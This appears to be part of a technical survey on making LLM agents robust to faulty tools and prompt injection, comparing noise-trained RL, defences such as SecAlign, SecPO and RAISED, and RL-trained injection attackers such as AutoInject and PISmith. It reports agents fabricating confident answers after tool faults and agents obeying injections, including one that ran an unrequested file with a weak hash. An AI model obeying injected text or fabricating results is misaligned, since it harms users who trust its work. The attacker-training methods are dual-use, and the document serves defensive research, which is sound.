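The other run would make some channels dishonest during training. It would need false test results and another way for the agent to discover the truth, so that checking could earn a reward. It would also need unwanted instructions that lower the reward if the agent obeys them, because false results alone wouldn't teach an agent to refuse orders. If learned reliance is the cause, attack success should rise less in this run than in the honest one. A lower rate in this run wouldn't by itself prove that honest RL had created the weakness, since the extra training could also repair one that existed before RL. Comparing the runs with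 the checkpoint from before RL would separate these possibilities.

Ye and colleagues' role probes could test the remaining explanation at the same checkpoints. If attack success rose with how strongly the probe classified the injected text as user text, and the channel made little further difference, role confusion would better explain why injected instructions work. If probe readings stayed the same during RL while attacks through test output became more successful, learned reliance would be the better explanation.

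The experiment would need about 290 attempts per channel at each of two checkpoints to detect a rise from 20% to 30%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Comparing the rise between two channels would take more attempts. The researchers should also repeat the training with several random seeds, because the same training can produce models with different weaknesses, as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) indicates.

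## Training in environments with random faults

Several research groups have trained agents with tools that sometimes fail or return bad data. They aim to improve reliability rather than security, since real services time out and return incomplete results even without an attacker. The training still matters for robustness to attacks because, unlike training with accurate tools, it includes tasks in which trusting a tool's output lowers the reward.

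The idea comes from domain randomisation in robotics. Engineers vary the friction, masses and textures in a simulator so that real conditions are likely to fall within the range the robot was trained on.

### How the training works

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, apply the idea to language-model agents with a method called NoisyAgent. The agents do customer-service tasks by talking to a simulated user and calling tools. Another language model adds two kinds of noise:

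- User noise makes a request ambiguous, changes what the user wants partway through, or adds irrelevant details.
- Tool noise makes a call fail, cuts its output short, puts incorrect or inconsistent information in it, or pads it with unnecessary text.

The noise never makes a task impossible. Training then works as follows:

1. The agent starts with clear requests and working tools.
2. It attempts each task 64 times. As training proceeds, noise affects a growing share of these attempts, up to half.
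3. The method calculates advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts.
4. It subtracts the success rate of the noisy attempts from that of the clean ones. When the gap for one type of noise falls below 5 percentage points, that noise becomes more severe and affects more attempts.

Step 3 gives the agent extra credit for succeeding despite noise. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed, but only one of four noisy attempts does. If GRPO compared all eight attempts together, every success would get an advantage of +1. When it compares clean and noisy attempts separately, each clean success gets +0.58 and the noisy success gets +1.73.

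### Scores with and without noise

Chen, Cai and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits changes to whole responses instead of single tokens. NoisyAgent itself builds on GSPO. The tests covered retail, airlines, telecoms, food delivery, in-store services and travel, and the noisy versions came from *AgentNoiseBench* (2026). Averaged over the six areas, the success rates in percent were:

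| Training | Qwen3-8B, clean | Qwen3-8B, noisy | Qwen3-32B, clean | Qwen3-32B, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 14.9 | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 28.0 | 21.3 | 35.1 | 27.0 |
| GSPO | 28.6 | 22.1 | 35.9 | 27.5 |
| NoisyAgent | 29.9 | 25.9 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Ordinary RL with GSPO improved the noisy and clean scores by about the same proportion. Under noise, the models kept about three-quarters of their clean score both before and after GSPO, compared with about 85% with NoisyAgent.

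NoisyAgent also did slightly better without noise. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that adding random text and distractions during RL helped stop agents from getting worse at kinds of tasks they hadn't trained on.

NoisyAgent shares many authors with AgentNoiseBench, and its training noise is similar to the benchmark's test noise. The scores are therefore better evidence about robustness to familiar faults than to new ones.

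The Chinese company Meituan, which took part in the NoisyAgent research, had already used this kind of training on a model with 560 billion parameters. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) compares RL with and without noise on two sets of customer-service tasks:

| Test | Before RL | RL without noise | RL with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench, clean | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
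| VitaBench, noisy | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-Bench, clean | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench, noisy | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

RL without noise raised the model's clean score on VitaBench by 18.6 points but its noisy score by only 7.0. The noisy score therefore fell from 63% of the clean score to 47%. This is weak evidence that RL with reliable tools taught the model to depend on them, because the noise included vague users as well as faulty tools, and the smaller Qwen3 models showed no such fall.

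### AgentRobustBench

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, separated the kinds of fault more carefully. They took 199 short tasks in which a model has to call the right tool with the right parameters, and altered them in 22 ways, each based on a documented problem in real software or an earlier study. They sorted the changes into four classes named after the parts of a decision process:

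- Observation changes are typos or rewordings in the user's request, and rewordings of tool descriptions. They lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points in every model.
- Action changes add a tool that the model shouldn't use, such as one with the same name as the right tool but the wrong parameters. They typically cost 10 to 20 points.
- Reward changes make the wrong tool look attractive. For example, its name may suggest that it is cheap or fast when its description lists a higher cost. They cost about 40 points on average.
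- Transition changes replace the result of the first call with an error, such as a timeout, a refused login or malformed data. The model then gets another turn. These cost about 30 points.

The names can be confusing because an agent also reads a transition error as an observation. The action and reward changes are closer to what a malicious tool operator could do by changing names and descriptions.

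Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters by GRPO on examples that contained the first three classes of change. They left out transition errors, which a fixed set of examples can't produce in response to a call. The table gives accuracy in percent, calculated from their clean scores and average losses:

| Training | Clean | Observation | Action | Reward | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
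| None | 60.8 | 59.4 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Fine-tuning, clean examples | 59.8 | 57.9 | 41.4 | 15.5 | 2.1 |
| RL, clean examples | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| RL, half altered | 65.8 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 29.4 | 42.6 |
| RL, all altered | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

RL on clean examples made the model better at ordinary tasks but worse at recovering from errors. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with accuracy after an error falling from 36.8% to 32.5%. Training without faults can therefore weaken an agent's response to them. Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples hurt recovery more than RL did, nearly eliminating it. Results were mixed for another RL project, MUA-RL, whose models recovered more often than the corresponding ordinary Qwen3 models at two sizes and less often at a third.

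RL on altered examples helped the model recover from errors it hadn't seen in training, reducing failed recoveries from 808 to 702. Cases in which the model gave up without another call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 460. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had become more persistent. Persistence is useful when a service is briefly unavailable, but it isn't the same as scepticism about observations. The errors in this test were obvious, and the model only had to try again.

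### How much noise an agent can learn from

Faults can also stop an agent from learning its task. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips with tools for finding flights, hotels and restaurants. In some training runs, each tool call had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. They then tested the models with working tools.

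Tool-call failure rates up to 5% made little difference to the final success rate. At 10%, the model learned more slowly and less steadily, and did clearly worse on every measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that it completed too few successful plans to learn from. The successful example plans used for fine-tuning had about nine tool calls each, so at a 10% failure rate, roughly 60% of attempts of that length would have at least one failed call.

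Because the tests contained no faults, the experiment shows how much training with faults can reduce performance, but not how much it improves robustness. The agent was also instructed to treat all tool output as "authoritative and complete", which did not encourage caution.

NoisyAgent could use noise in up to half of all training attempts partly because it kept the rest clean. When Chen, Cai and colleagues added noise to every training attempt, Qwen3-8B's clean score on food delivery was 14.8%, compared with 21.3% after RL without noise and 22.3% with the full method. Its score under noise was 13.3%, compared with 21.5% with the full method. Removing the gradual schedule lowered the score under noise by only 1.5 points, so mixing in clean attempts mattered much more.

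### What agents can learn from faults

An agent that encounters faults in training can learn to retry a failed call, use another tool, compare two sources, or confirm that a change took effect. The faults determine which of these behaviors earn reward, and therefore which ones it learns.

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes faults that call for different responses. In some tasks, the agent can succeed by retrying. In others, a tool stays blocked and the agent has to find an alternative. In the rest, every route is blocked and the right response is to stop. The faults include visible errors as well as stale, incomplete or false data that comes with no warning.

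RL on these tasks raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success under faults on new retail tasks from 20.1% to 26.4% and left its performance without faults unchanged. Ordinary GRPO made almost no difference in a related comparison. Giving the model written advice about recovery during the task helped more than RL. With this advice, the untrained model reached 36.9% and the trained model reached 40.8%.

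The finding on false data is the most relevant to falsified tool outputs. Advice alone lowered success on tasks with factual errors from 33.8% to 29.2%, but the trained model with the same advice reached 39.8%. RL may therefore be able to teach an agent to cope with false statements that carry no warning. However, the 39.8% figure comes from a single training run, in which no tool could return more than two bad results in a row unless it was openly blocked. An agent could learn from this that the third result is always true, but an attacker needn't follow the same limit.

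Agents also received no reward for stopping when every route was blocked. Stopping to ask the user is often the best response to an attack, and this training would do little to encourage it.

Training with noise does not always lead to more checking. In noisy retail tasks, the NoisyAgent version of Qwen3-8B made 11.4 tool calls on average, compared with 13.7 after GSPO. Chen, Cai and colleagues interpret this as less wasted effort, which is probably right for random faults. But an agent that makes fewer calls may have fewer independent results to compare.

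### Why this isn't security

Training with random faults aims for good average performance over a chosen mix of faults:

max over π of the average over ν of *J*(π, ν)

*J* is the agent's expected total reward and ν is a random pattern of faults. Security depends on the lowest *J* across the fault patterns an attacker can produce, not on the average *J*. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, treats adversarial randomisation as a separate method because small, carefully chosen changes can badly disrupt a robot's behaviour.

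Suppose an agent responds correctly to all but one of 1,000 possible messages. An attacker who finds that message can send it every time. But if training picks messages at random, a group of 32 attempts with one message each has only about a 3% chance of including it, and the agent's mistake lowers the average reward by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Agents' error rates can differ greatly even among a few ordinary faults. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, four agents gave a confident wrong answer in 17.3% of 2,100 runs with faults, but the rate was 38.3% when a tool returned incomplete data that looked normal. When a tool denied permission, the agents mostly admitted failure or gave no answer, and fabricated one in only 15.3% of runs. An attacker would choose the incomplete data, or write something more convincing. The agents seldom questioned the data they received. In 91%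 of runs with incomplete or malformed data, they repeated the affected call at most once.

Attackers can also return false results repeatedly. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave data-analysis agents false results but left the original tables intact. When only the first result was false, redoing the task was a strong remedy because the later results were accurate. When later results could also be false, agents sometimes checked and still adopted the wrong answer. Habitual retrying also gives a compromised service more chances to send its message.

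Occasional false results don't necessarily make it worthwhile for an agent to distrust a test. In the patch example, obeying the test is better than ignoring it until about 21% of results are false, so training with a 5% or 10% fault rate would still reward obedience. Training could also reward running a reliable check, but only if the penalty for running it is less than 0.034 of the reward at a 5% fault rate, or 0.068 at 10%.

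Random faults resemble injected instructions even less. Learning to ignore unnecessary text in tool output might help against some injected instructions, but none of the noise described here contained an order that the agent had to refuse.

Some older evidence suggests that training with random noise can help against attacks. Kos and Song retrained a Pong agent on frames with random pixel noise, and it became more resistant to perturbations computed to mislead it. Before retraining, those perturbations had worked at far lower strengths than random noise. Kos and Song call the result preliminary and warn that other attacks might still succeed. When they mapped the agent's choices for slightly altered frames, the map looked no smoother after retraining. A false test result such as "42 passed" is also a larger change to an agent's observations than pixel noise.

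No published experiment appears to have tested noise-trained language-model agents against deliberate attacks. In the closest one, Yang, Song and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on false search results, which did not measurably reduce how often it adopted them. A direct test would compare an ordinary model with its noise-trained version while an attacker chose the false results and when they appeared. Zhou and colleagues have released their trained models, so a first version of this test would need no new training.

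## Training agents to act the same with and without an injection

Training with random faults gives an agent no practice at ignoring injected instructions. Several groups have trained models specifically to ignore them. They insert an unwanted instruction into the untrusted text of an ordinary task and train the model to respond as it would have without the insertion. In the leap-year example, the log would contain an added request to put a smiley in the README, and the model would be trained to write the fix it would have written after reading the original log.

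Let *x* be the clean context and *x̃* the same context with the injection. Let π₀ be a frozen copy of the original model and π the model in training. The aim is

π(· | *x̃*) = π₀(· | *x*)

These methods resemble the SA-MDP penalty, which trained robots to keep their action probabilities the same across the perturbation set. But that penalty compares a policy with itself, so a policy that ignores every observation satisfies it. These methods rule out that solution by taking their target from a frozen model that still uses its tools. SA-MDP training also searches the set for the worst observation, while these methods train on the injections their developers inserted, and an attacker can search for others.

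### Separating instructions from data

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, gave the model two separate inputs, one for the application's instructions and one for the data. Databases use a similar separation to stop attackers from hiding commands in a web form. In StruQ, a program marks the boundary with reserved tokens and removes anything in the data that imitates them. The model then learns from examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the response *y*⁺ follows only the real one. The loss is ordinary imitation:

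−log π(*y*⁺ | *x̃*)

A database enforces the separation between commands and data, but a language model reads both as one sequence and has to learn to respect the boundary. After models were trained to respect it, hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to optimise its text, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97% before the training.

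*SecAlign* (2024) added a response to avoid, *y*⁻, which answers the injected instruction. It trained on these pairs of responses with DPO, whose loss is

−log σ(*m*), where *m* = β [log π(*y*⁺ | *x̃*)/π₀(*y*⁺ | *x̃*) − log π(*y*⁻ | *x̃*)/π₀(*y*⁻ | *x̃*)]

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The margin *m* measures how much training has increased the model's preference for the good response. It starts at 0, where the loss is 0.69, and the loss approaches 0 as the margin grows. The paper did not present SecAlign as a complete solution and mentioned agents only as a possible future use.

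### Why the training damaged agents

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) applied SecAlign to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. After the training, the share of tasks the model completed on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after general instructions in the system prompt, so the model treated the request as the injection and could return an empty reply.

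Chen and colleagues moved nearly half the injections to the beginning of the data. They also had the original model write both responses, *y*⁺ from the clean context and *y*⁻ from the injected instruction alone. With both changes, the model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks, and the success rate of static attacks fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. When GPT-5 wrote the responses instead, the model completed 57.7% of tasks and 7.7% of attacks succeeded, probably because the responses shifted the model towards GPT-5's style.

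The jump from 59.8% to 84.5% is specific to this Llama model, and other models lost one or two points. The training happened to stop the Llama model from writing malformed tool calls and repeating itself, for reasons Chen and colleagues could not determine.

Protection against optimised attacks remained weak. On AlpacaFarm, which tests single questions instead of agent tasks, the GCG attack succeeded 98.1% of the time against the original 70-billion-parameter model, 53.8% after SecAlign and 47.1% after Meta-SecAlign.

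### Changing the reference point

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, attribute part of this weakness to what DPO compares the model with. The margin *m* measures progress relative to the original model reading the same injection. If the original nearly always obeys, a model can improve on it a great deal and still obey. SecPO compares the model with the original reading the clean context instead:

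*m* = β [log π(*y*⁺ | *x̃*)/π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log π(*y*⁻ | *x̃*)/π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)]

For any one example, both losses push the weights in the same direction, with a strength proportional to σ(−*m*). They differ in how hard they push. Let Δ be how far the injection shifted the original model's preference from *y*⁺ towards *y*⁻, measured in log-odds. Then

*m*(SecPO) = *m*(DPO) − βΔ

If β is 0.1, Δ is 50 and DPO's margin has reached 3, DPO's gradient weight has fallen to 0.05, while SecPO's is still 0.88. SecPO therefore continues to update the model substantially on the examples where the injection had the strongest effect.

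Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger injections, which another language model had refined over as many as 240 attempts each. This table gives results for Qwen3.6-27B, in percent. The adaptive attacker had up to 800 attempts at each task, and SEP is another test with single questions:

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with stronger injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed without an attack | 89.7 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
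| AgentDojo, static attack success | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, adaptive attack success | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| SEP, static attack success | 98.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| SEP, adaptive attack success | 100.0 | 93.7 | 13.3 |

Meta-SecAlign stopped almost all static attacks but few adaptive ones. On SEP, the new method's stronger injections alone lowered adaptive attack success from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding its new loss lowered it to 13.3%. The AgentDojo runs also used a prompt that repeated the user's request, so the low static attack success rates there are not due to training alone.

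### Matching every token

Preference training only requires the model to favour one whole response over another. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, instead match the original model's probabilities for every token it might write next:

loss = Σᵢ KL(π₀(· | *h*ᵢ) ‖ π(· | *h̃*ᵢ))

The KL divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The original model always receives the clean history *h*ᵢ. The model in training receives *h̃*ᵢ, a version of that history with injections in half the examples and no changes in the other half. The unchanged half discourages the model from drifting from its ordinary behaviour. Dhouib and colleagues call this self-distillation, because the model learns from an earlier copy of itself.

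They compared it with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on the same training data. The test was AgentDyn, whose tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life can require an agent to act on text from third parties. The results for Gemma-4-12B, in percent, were:

| Training | Tasks completed without an attack | Static attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.5 | 1.5 |
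| DPO | 48.6 | 2.3 |
| Self-distillation | 55.5 | 2.1 |
| Self-distillation on self-written tasks (RAISED) | 60.0 | 1.6 |

All four training methods stopped nearly every static attack, but they differed greatly in how much useful work the agent could still do. The supervised model would have ranked best if only attack success had been measured.

On AgentDojo, RAISED lowered Gemma's attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0% and its clean performance by one point. Dhouib and colleagues make no claim about adaptive attacks. They tried to train an attacker, but it never succeeded against most of the models and so had nothing to learn from. Meta-SecAlign's results show that a low success rate for static attacks is a poor predictor of how well a better attacker could do.

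RAISED's loss makes it possible to compare the result with the SA-MDP theory, which bounds an attack's damage by the total variation distance *D* between action probabilities. Dhouib and colleagues measured the KL divergence between a model's predictions with an injection and the original model's clean predictions. On 88 AgentDojo examples, it averaged 0.338 for the original model and 0.011 after RAISED. A standard inequality,

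*D* ≤ √(KL/2)

implies that the average distance after RAISED was at most about 7%, while the original model's could have been as high as 41%. This is a large improvement but not a guarantee. For a task with 100 tool calls, the theory needs *D* below 1% for the worst injection, not for an average one.

### Ignoring useful diagnostics

An agent that learns to ignore instructions in tool output may also ignore instructions it needs. Dhouib and colleagues collected 11 harmless tasks in which a tool's output contained a necessary next step. In one, an error message named the record that the agent should have released. The supervised model reported the task as finished but released nothing. In another, an error message gave the correct version of a menu to publish, but a model trained with the Meta-SecAlign recipe published the original.

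Models trained with supervised fine-tuning completed none of the 11 tasks, and those trained with the Meta-SecAlign recipe failed to complete six. The original models and RAISED completed all 11. Dhouib and colleagues chose these tasks to illustrate the failure, so the counts don't show how common it is. But debugging depends on following instructions in program output. If a failing test prints "run the database migration first", a coding agent that won't act on that message can't fix the test.

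RAISED addresses this problem by having the original model write its own tasks. The model invents a small environment with working tools, a user request and an automatic check of success. It solves the task in a separate run, and in another run it inserts injections into the tool outputs without seeing the user's request. Many of the tasks require the agent to follow a correction, a recovery step or other guidance from a tool. When Dhouib and colleagues stopped steering the model towards such tasks, performance on AgentDyn without injections fell from 60.0% to 56.7%, about the same as with an existing dataset.

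More training can also damage abilities unrelated to tool use. Doubling the number of steps with the Meta-SecAlign recipe made another model, Nemotron-3-Nano, more resistant to attacks, but its score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. RAISED scored 66.2%, compared with 67.8% for the original model.

SecPO shows that preference training doesn't have to make an agent ignore its tools. The trained model scored 71.7% on AgentDyn without injections, the same as the original Qwen model. In one task, the agent looked up the rating of some shoes, found that it was below the user's minimum and bought a better pair, but the user had already said what to do with the rating. Training a model to follow instructions in untrusted data only when they are consistent with the user's request is an open problem, according to Chen, Peng and colleagues. Most of the useful advice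 in error messages consists of instructions that are consistent with the user's request in this way.

### Matching activations instead of words

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a loss on outputs has to cover all of them. Meta-SecAlign and SecPO avoided this by training Qwen3.6-27B with its reasoning switched off.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, match the model's internal state just before it begins to reason. The last six or so tokens of the prompt are formatting markers, which are the same with and without an injection. Training makes the activations *h* at these tokens match those of the original model reading the clean prompt, *h*₀:

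loss = Σ over layers and shared tokens of ‖*h*(*x̃*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

Shah and colleagues compared this with a version that imitates the original model's clean output, including its reasoning. Both versions trained on the same 500 pairs of prompts and some ordinary questions. The attacker wanted the reply to begin with "Hacked!". The adaptive attacker, itself a language model trained against each defended model, had eight attempts per question. MMLU tests general knowledge. All figures are percentages:

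| Model | What training matches | AlpacaFarm, static attack success | AlpacaFarm, adaptive attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No training | 64.8 | 96.3 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Outputs | 2.5 | 94.4 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Activations | 0.7 | 59.3 | 76.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No training | 80.3 | 100.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Outputs | 27.6 | 57.4 | 72.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Activations | 39.3 | 37.0 | 74.9 |

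Matching activations protected four of the five models better against the adaptive attacker, but it lowered general knowledge scores by several points. On Gemma-4-E4B, both methods cut the success rate of static attacks to about 3% or less, but the adaptive attacker still succeeded on nearly every question.

Matching outputs may still be practical for reasoning models if the training injections are strong enough. Chen, Peng and colleagues reused their injections to train a reasoning model with SecOPD, another self-distillation method. On DTaP, a large benchmark of agent tasks, attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence, 48.4% after training on SecOPD's original data and 15.5% after training on the stronger injections.

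### Whether robustness carries over between channels

An agent could learn to resist injections in documents but still follow them in test output. The placement experiment found a similar difference between channels in finished models. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) tested how far robustness gained in training depends on the channel by delivering the same malicious text through different channels.

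The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. The model solves a problem, then receives malicious text as a follow-up message, a retrieved document, a tool output or a message from another agent, and answers again. An attack succeeds if the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. Some of the malicious texts are instructions to ignore the earlier reasoning, some are false solutions, and some are wrong answers presented as verified.

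Mishra and colleagues tested six checkpoints from training against attacks in follow-up messages. Attacks delivered that way succeeded in 18% of 960 attempts, but the same text succeeded in 53% when it arrived as a retrieved document. The format, position and labels changed along with the channel, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered, but the results from follow-up messages clearly overstated robustness to retrieved documents.

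TRACER then trains the model with GRPO on attacks from one or more chosen channels. The reward combines five scores for the second answer:

- whether it is correct (weight 0.25)
- whether each reasoning step is valid (0.25)
- whether it keeps the sound parts of the first solution (0.20)
- whether it changed its answer only for good evidence (0.20)
- whether it avoids unnecessary length (0.10)

A further loss applies when the first answer was right and the new text is false. At important points in the first solution, it compares the model's token probabilities before the attack, *p*, with those after it, *p̃*:

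α KL(*p* ‖ *p̃*) − (1 − α) log *p̃*(*z*)

Here *z* is the token the model originally wrote, and α balances the two terms. This is RAISED's idea applied only to selected tokens.

For retrieved documents, attack success fell from 65.5% to 6.1%, while accuracy without an attack stayed around 80%. Training with only a reward for correct answers reduced attack success only to 21.3%. The full reward reduced it to 13.8%, and adding the extra loss reduced it to 6.1%. Attacks written with knowledge of the defence still succeeded 23.8% of the time, compared with 70.0% against the original model.

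The robustness carried over only partly to other channels. After training on retrieved documents, attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time through tool output and 26.5% through messages from another agent, about four times the rate for documents. Training on tool output gave weaker protection in its own channel, but attack success rates were similar across all four channels, ranging from 15.0% for tool output to 20.2%. Training on both documents and tool output gave the small model its lowest average rate, 13.9%, and its lowest rate for documents, 5.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 9.4% after one pass of training on documents alone, so the gap may shrink as models get larger.

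Each test used only 200 problems, so small differences between channels may be due to chance. The gap between 6% and 26% is probably real, and suggests that developers of coding agents should put training injections in test output, compiler errors and logs as well as in files.

SecPO provides some evidence that robustness can carry over much further. Its training used only text injections from simple one-question tasks. When an adaptive attacker wrote instructions on images, none of three attacks succeeded in 1,600 attempts per case, while 77% to 100% succeeded against Meta-SecAlign. This may be because SecPO puts all untrusted content under one role marker, whatever its source. But Meta-SecAlign uses the same marker, so the marker can't be enough by itself.

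### When there is no clean version

Training pairs are easy to make because the developers add the injections themselves. They also know which text is untrusted, and these methods assume that the harness can identify it in deployment too. That assumption fails when a harness condenses a long conversation into a summary that doesn't mark which text is untrusted.

A compromised service may also return the attacker's message instead of a normal reply. If removing the message leaves nothing useful, the clean context provides little basis for deciding what the agent should do. The agent should probably stop or ask its user, but the original model might not do so. Self-distillation copies the original model's mistakes along with its good behaviour, as Dhouib and colleagues acknowledge.

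False facts are a more fundamental problem, because a false "42 passed" replaces the true result instead of sitting beside it.

Suppose developers tried self-distillation in the earlier patch example, where 70% of patches are correct. They invert half the test results and train the model to act as the original model would have after seeing the true result. Of all training examples, 35% show "passed" for a correct patch and 15% show it for a broken one, so the target after "passed" is to submit 70% of the time and revise 30% of the time. The target after "failed" is the same. The model minimizes its loss by matching these rates, so it learns to ignore the test and submit a random 70% of patches. Its average reward is 0.52, compared with 0.94 for following true results and 0.80 for always revising.

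The model could do better if its context contained other evidence about the patch. In TRACER, the success rate of attacks that stated a supposedly verified wrong answer fell from 54.5% before training on retrieved documents to 3.4% after it. The model had already solved those problems correctly, however, and its solution was still in the context. This is encouraging for false claims that an agent can check against its own work, but it doesn't help when the false result is the agent's only evidence.

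Chen, Peng and colleagues leave this problem open. They give the example of a false bug report that contains no instruction but leads an agent to conclude it should download the attacker's package.

### Tests on coding tasks

Most of these methods have had little testing on software work. StruQ, SecAlign and activation consistency training were designed and evaluated mainly for single-turn tasks, and TRACER for mathematics. RAISED's tests included ordinary programming problems without attacks, and GitHub tasks such as inviting a collaborator, which involve little or no programming.

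Meta-SecAlign has the most direct independent evidence, which comes from the INFUSE comparison described earlier. That comparison used attacks prepared in advance, and its tasks include fixing bugs and deploying software.

The DTaP evaluation of SecPO covered 1,838 cases in 12 areas, including some coding tasks. The attack success rate across the whole benchmark was 50.8% without a defence, 45.9% with Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% with SecPO. In one attack that still worked against SecPO, the user asked the agent to repair a Python environment. According to the project's README, the tests would pass only if the agent also created and ran a file that used a weak hash function. The agent repaired the environment, then created and ran the file.

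In 75 of the 140 attacks that succeeded against SecPO on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's task. Many of the injections presented the unwanted action as a necessary step in that task, much as the CARI messages presented theirs as a fix for a failing test.

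## Training agents against attackers that learn

The training injections in the previous section came from templates, or from a language model that had refined them before training began. An attacker can instead use RL to train a model against the agent they want to exploit. Developers can do the same to test a finished agent, or they can train the agent and the attacking model together so that the agent keeps facing attacks it hasn't yet learned to resist.

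### How an attacker learns

The attacker is a language model with a goal, such as getting a coding agent to invite a stranger to a private repository. It receives the user's task and some of the text around the place where it may write. Training repeats four steps:

1. The attacker writes several candidate texts for the same task.
2. The harness puts each text into a tool return or a file, and the victim carries on with its work.
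3. A program or another language model checks whether the victim took the attacker's action. The reward is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't.
4. GRPO or a similar method makes the successful texts more likely.

This is the search for the worst adversary in an SA-MDP, carried out with text.

The main difficulty is that a strong victim almost never fails at first. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. If *s* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that a group of *K* attempts contains both a success and a failure is, as Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Climbing the Hill*,

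1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ

With 16 attempts per group, this is about 81% when *s* is 10%, but only 1.6% when *s* is 0.1%.

One remedy is to give credit for coming closer to success. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, present an attacker called AutoInject with the reward

*R* = α *r*_attack + β *r*_task + γ *r*_compare

The first term rewards the attacker when the attack succeeds, and the optional second term rewards it when the victim also finishes its user's task. The third term is another language model's estimate of how likely the new text is to work better than the best one so far, which gives the attacker something to learn from even when every attempt fails.

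AutoInject has only 1.5 billion parameters, and it could query the victim up to 260 times for each combination of user task and attacker goal. On AgentDojo, it succeeded 58.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best template. Against GPT-5-nano, the rates were 11.5% and 1.6%. Template attacks never succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to favor responses that ignore injections, but AutoInject succeeded 21.88% of the time.

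GPT-5-nano also completed 90.2% of its users' tasks under this attack, compared with 80.4% without it. The attacker earned reward when the agent completed the user's task, and part of the gain may come from having many runs to choose from. The attack is harder to notice when users get the work they asked for.

Rare successes cause another problem. GRPO tends to make the attacker repeat the first text that works, so it stops exploring. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, add a bonus for varied output when the attacker's texts become too uniform, and multiply the advantage of successful texts by up to about five when successes are rare. They trained the attacker on 100 question-answering examples and tested it against the smaller Meta-SecAlign-8B on 13 sets of text tasks:

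| Training method | Success rate of a single attempt |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 5% |
| GRPO with extra weight on successes | 9% |
| GRPO with the variety bonus | 57% |
| PISmith, with both | 87% |

Hand-written attacks succeeded 4% to 7% of the time against the same model. Training PISmith on two more datasets raised its success rate to 99%. A defence can therefore look strong against an attacker trained with plain GRPO only because that training was poor.

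### Training on weaker victims first

PISmith still needs an occasional success to learn from, and it found none when Yin, Jin and colleagues trained it directly against Luna and Terra, two variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. So they used a curriculum, training the same attacker against increasingly robust victims. Before each stage, they froze the attacker and checked that it sometimes succeeded against the next victim.

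The attacker had 4 billion parameters and trained only on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks. The test also included shopping and daily-life tasks:

| Victim in the test | Victims in training, in order | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5-nano, Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 69.6% | 93.8% |
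| GPT-5.6 Terra | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5-nano, Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

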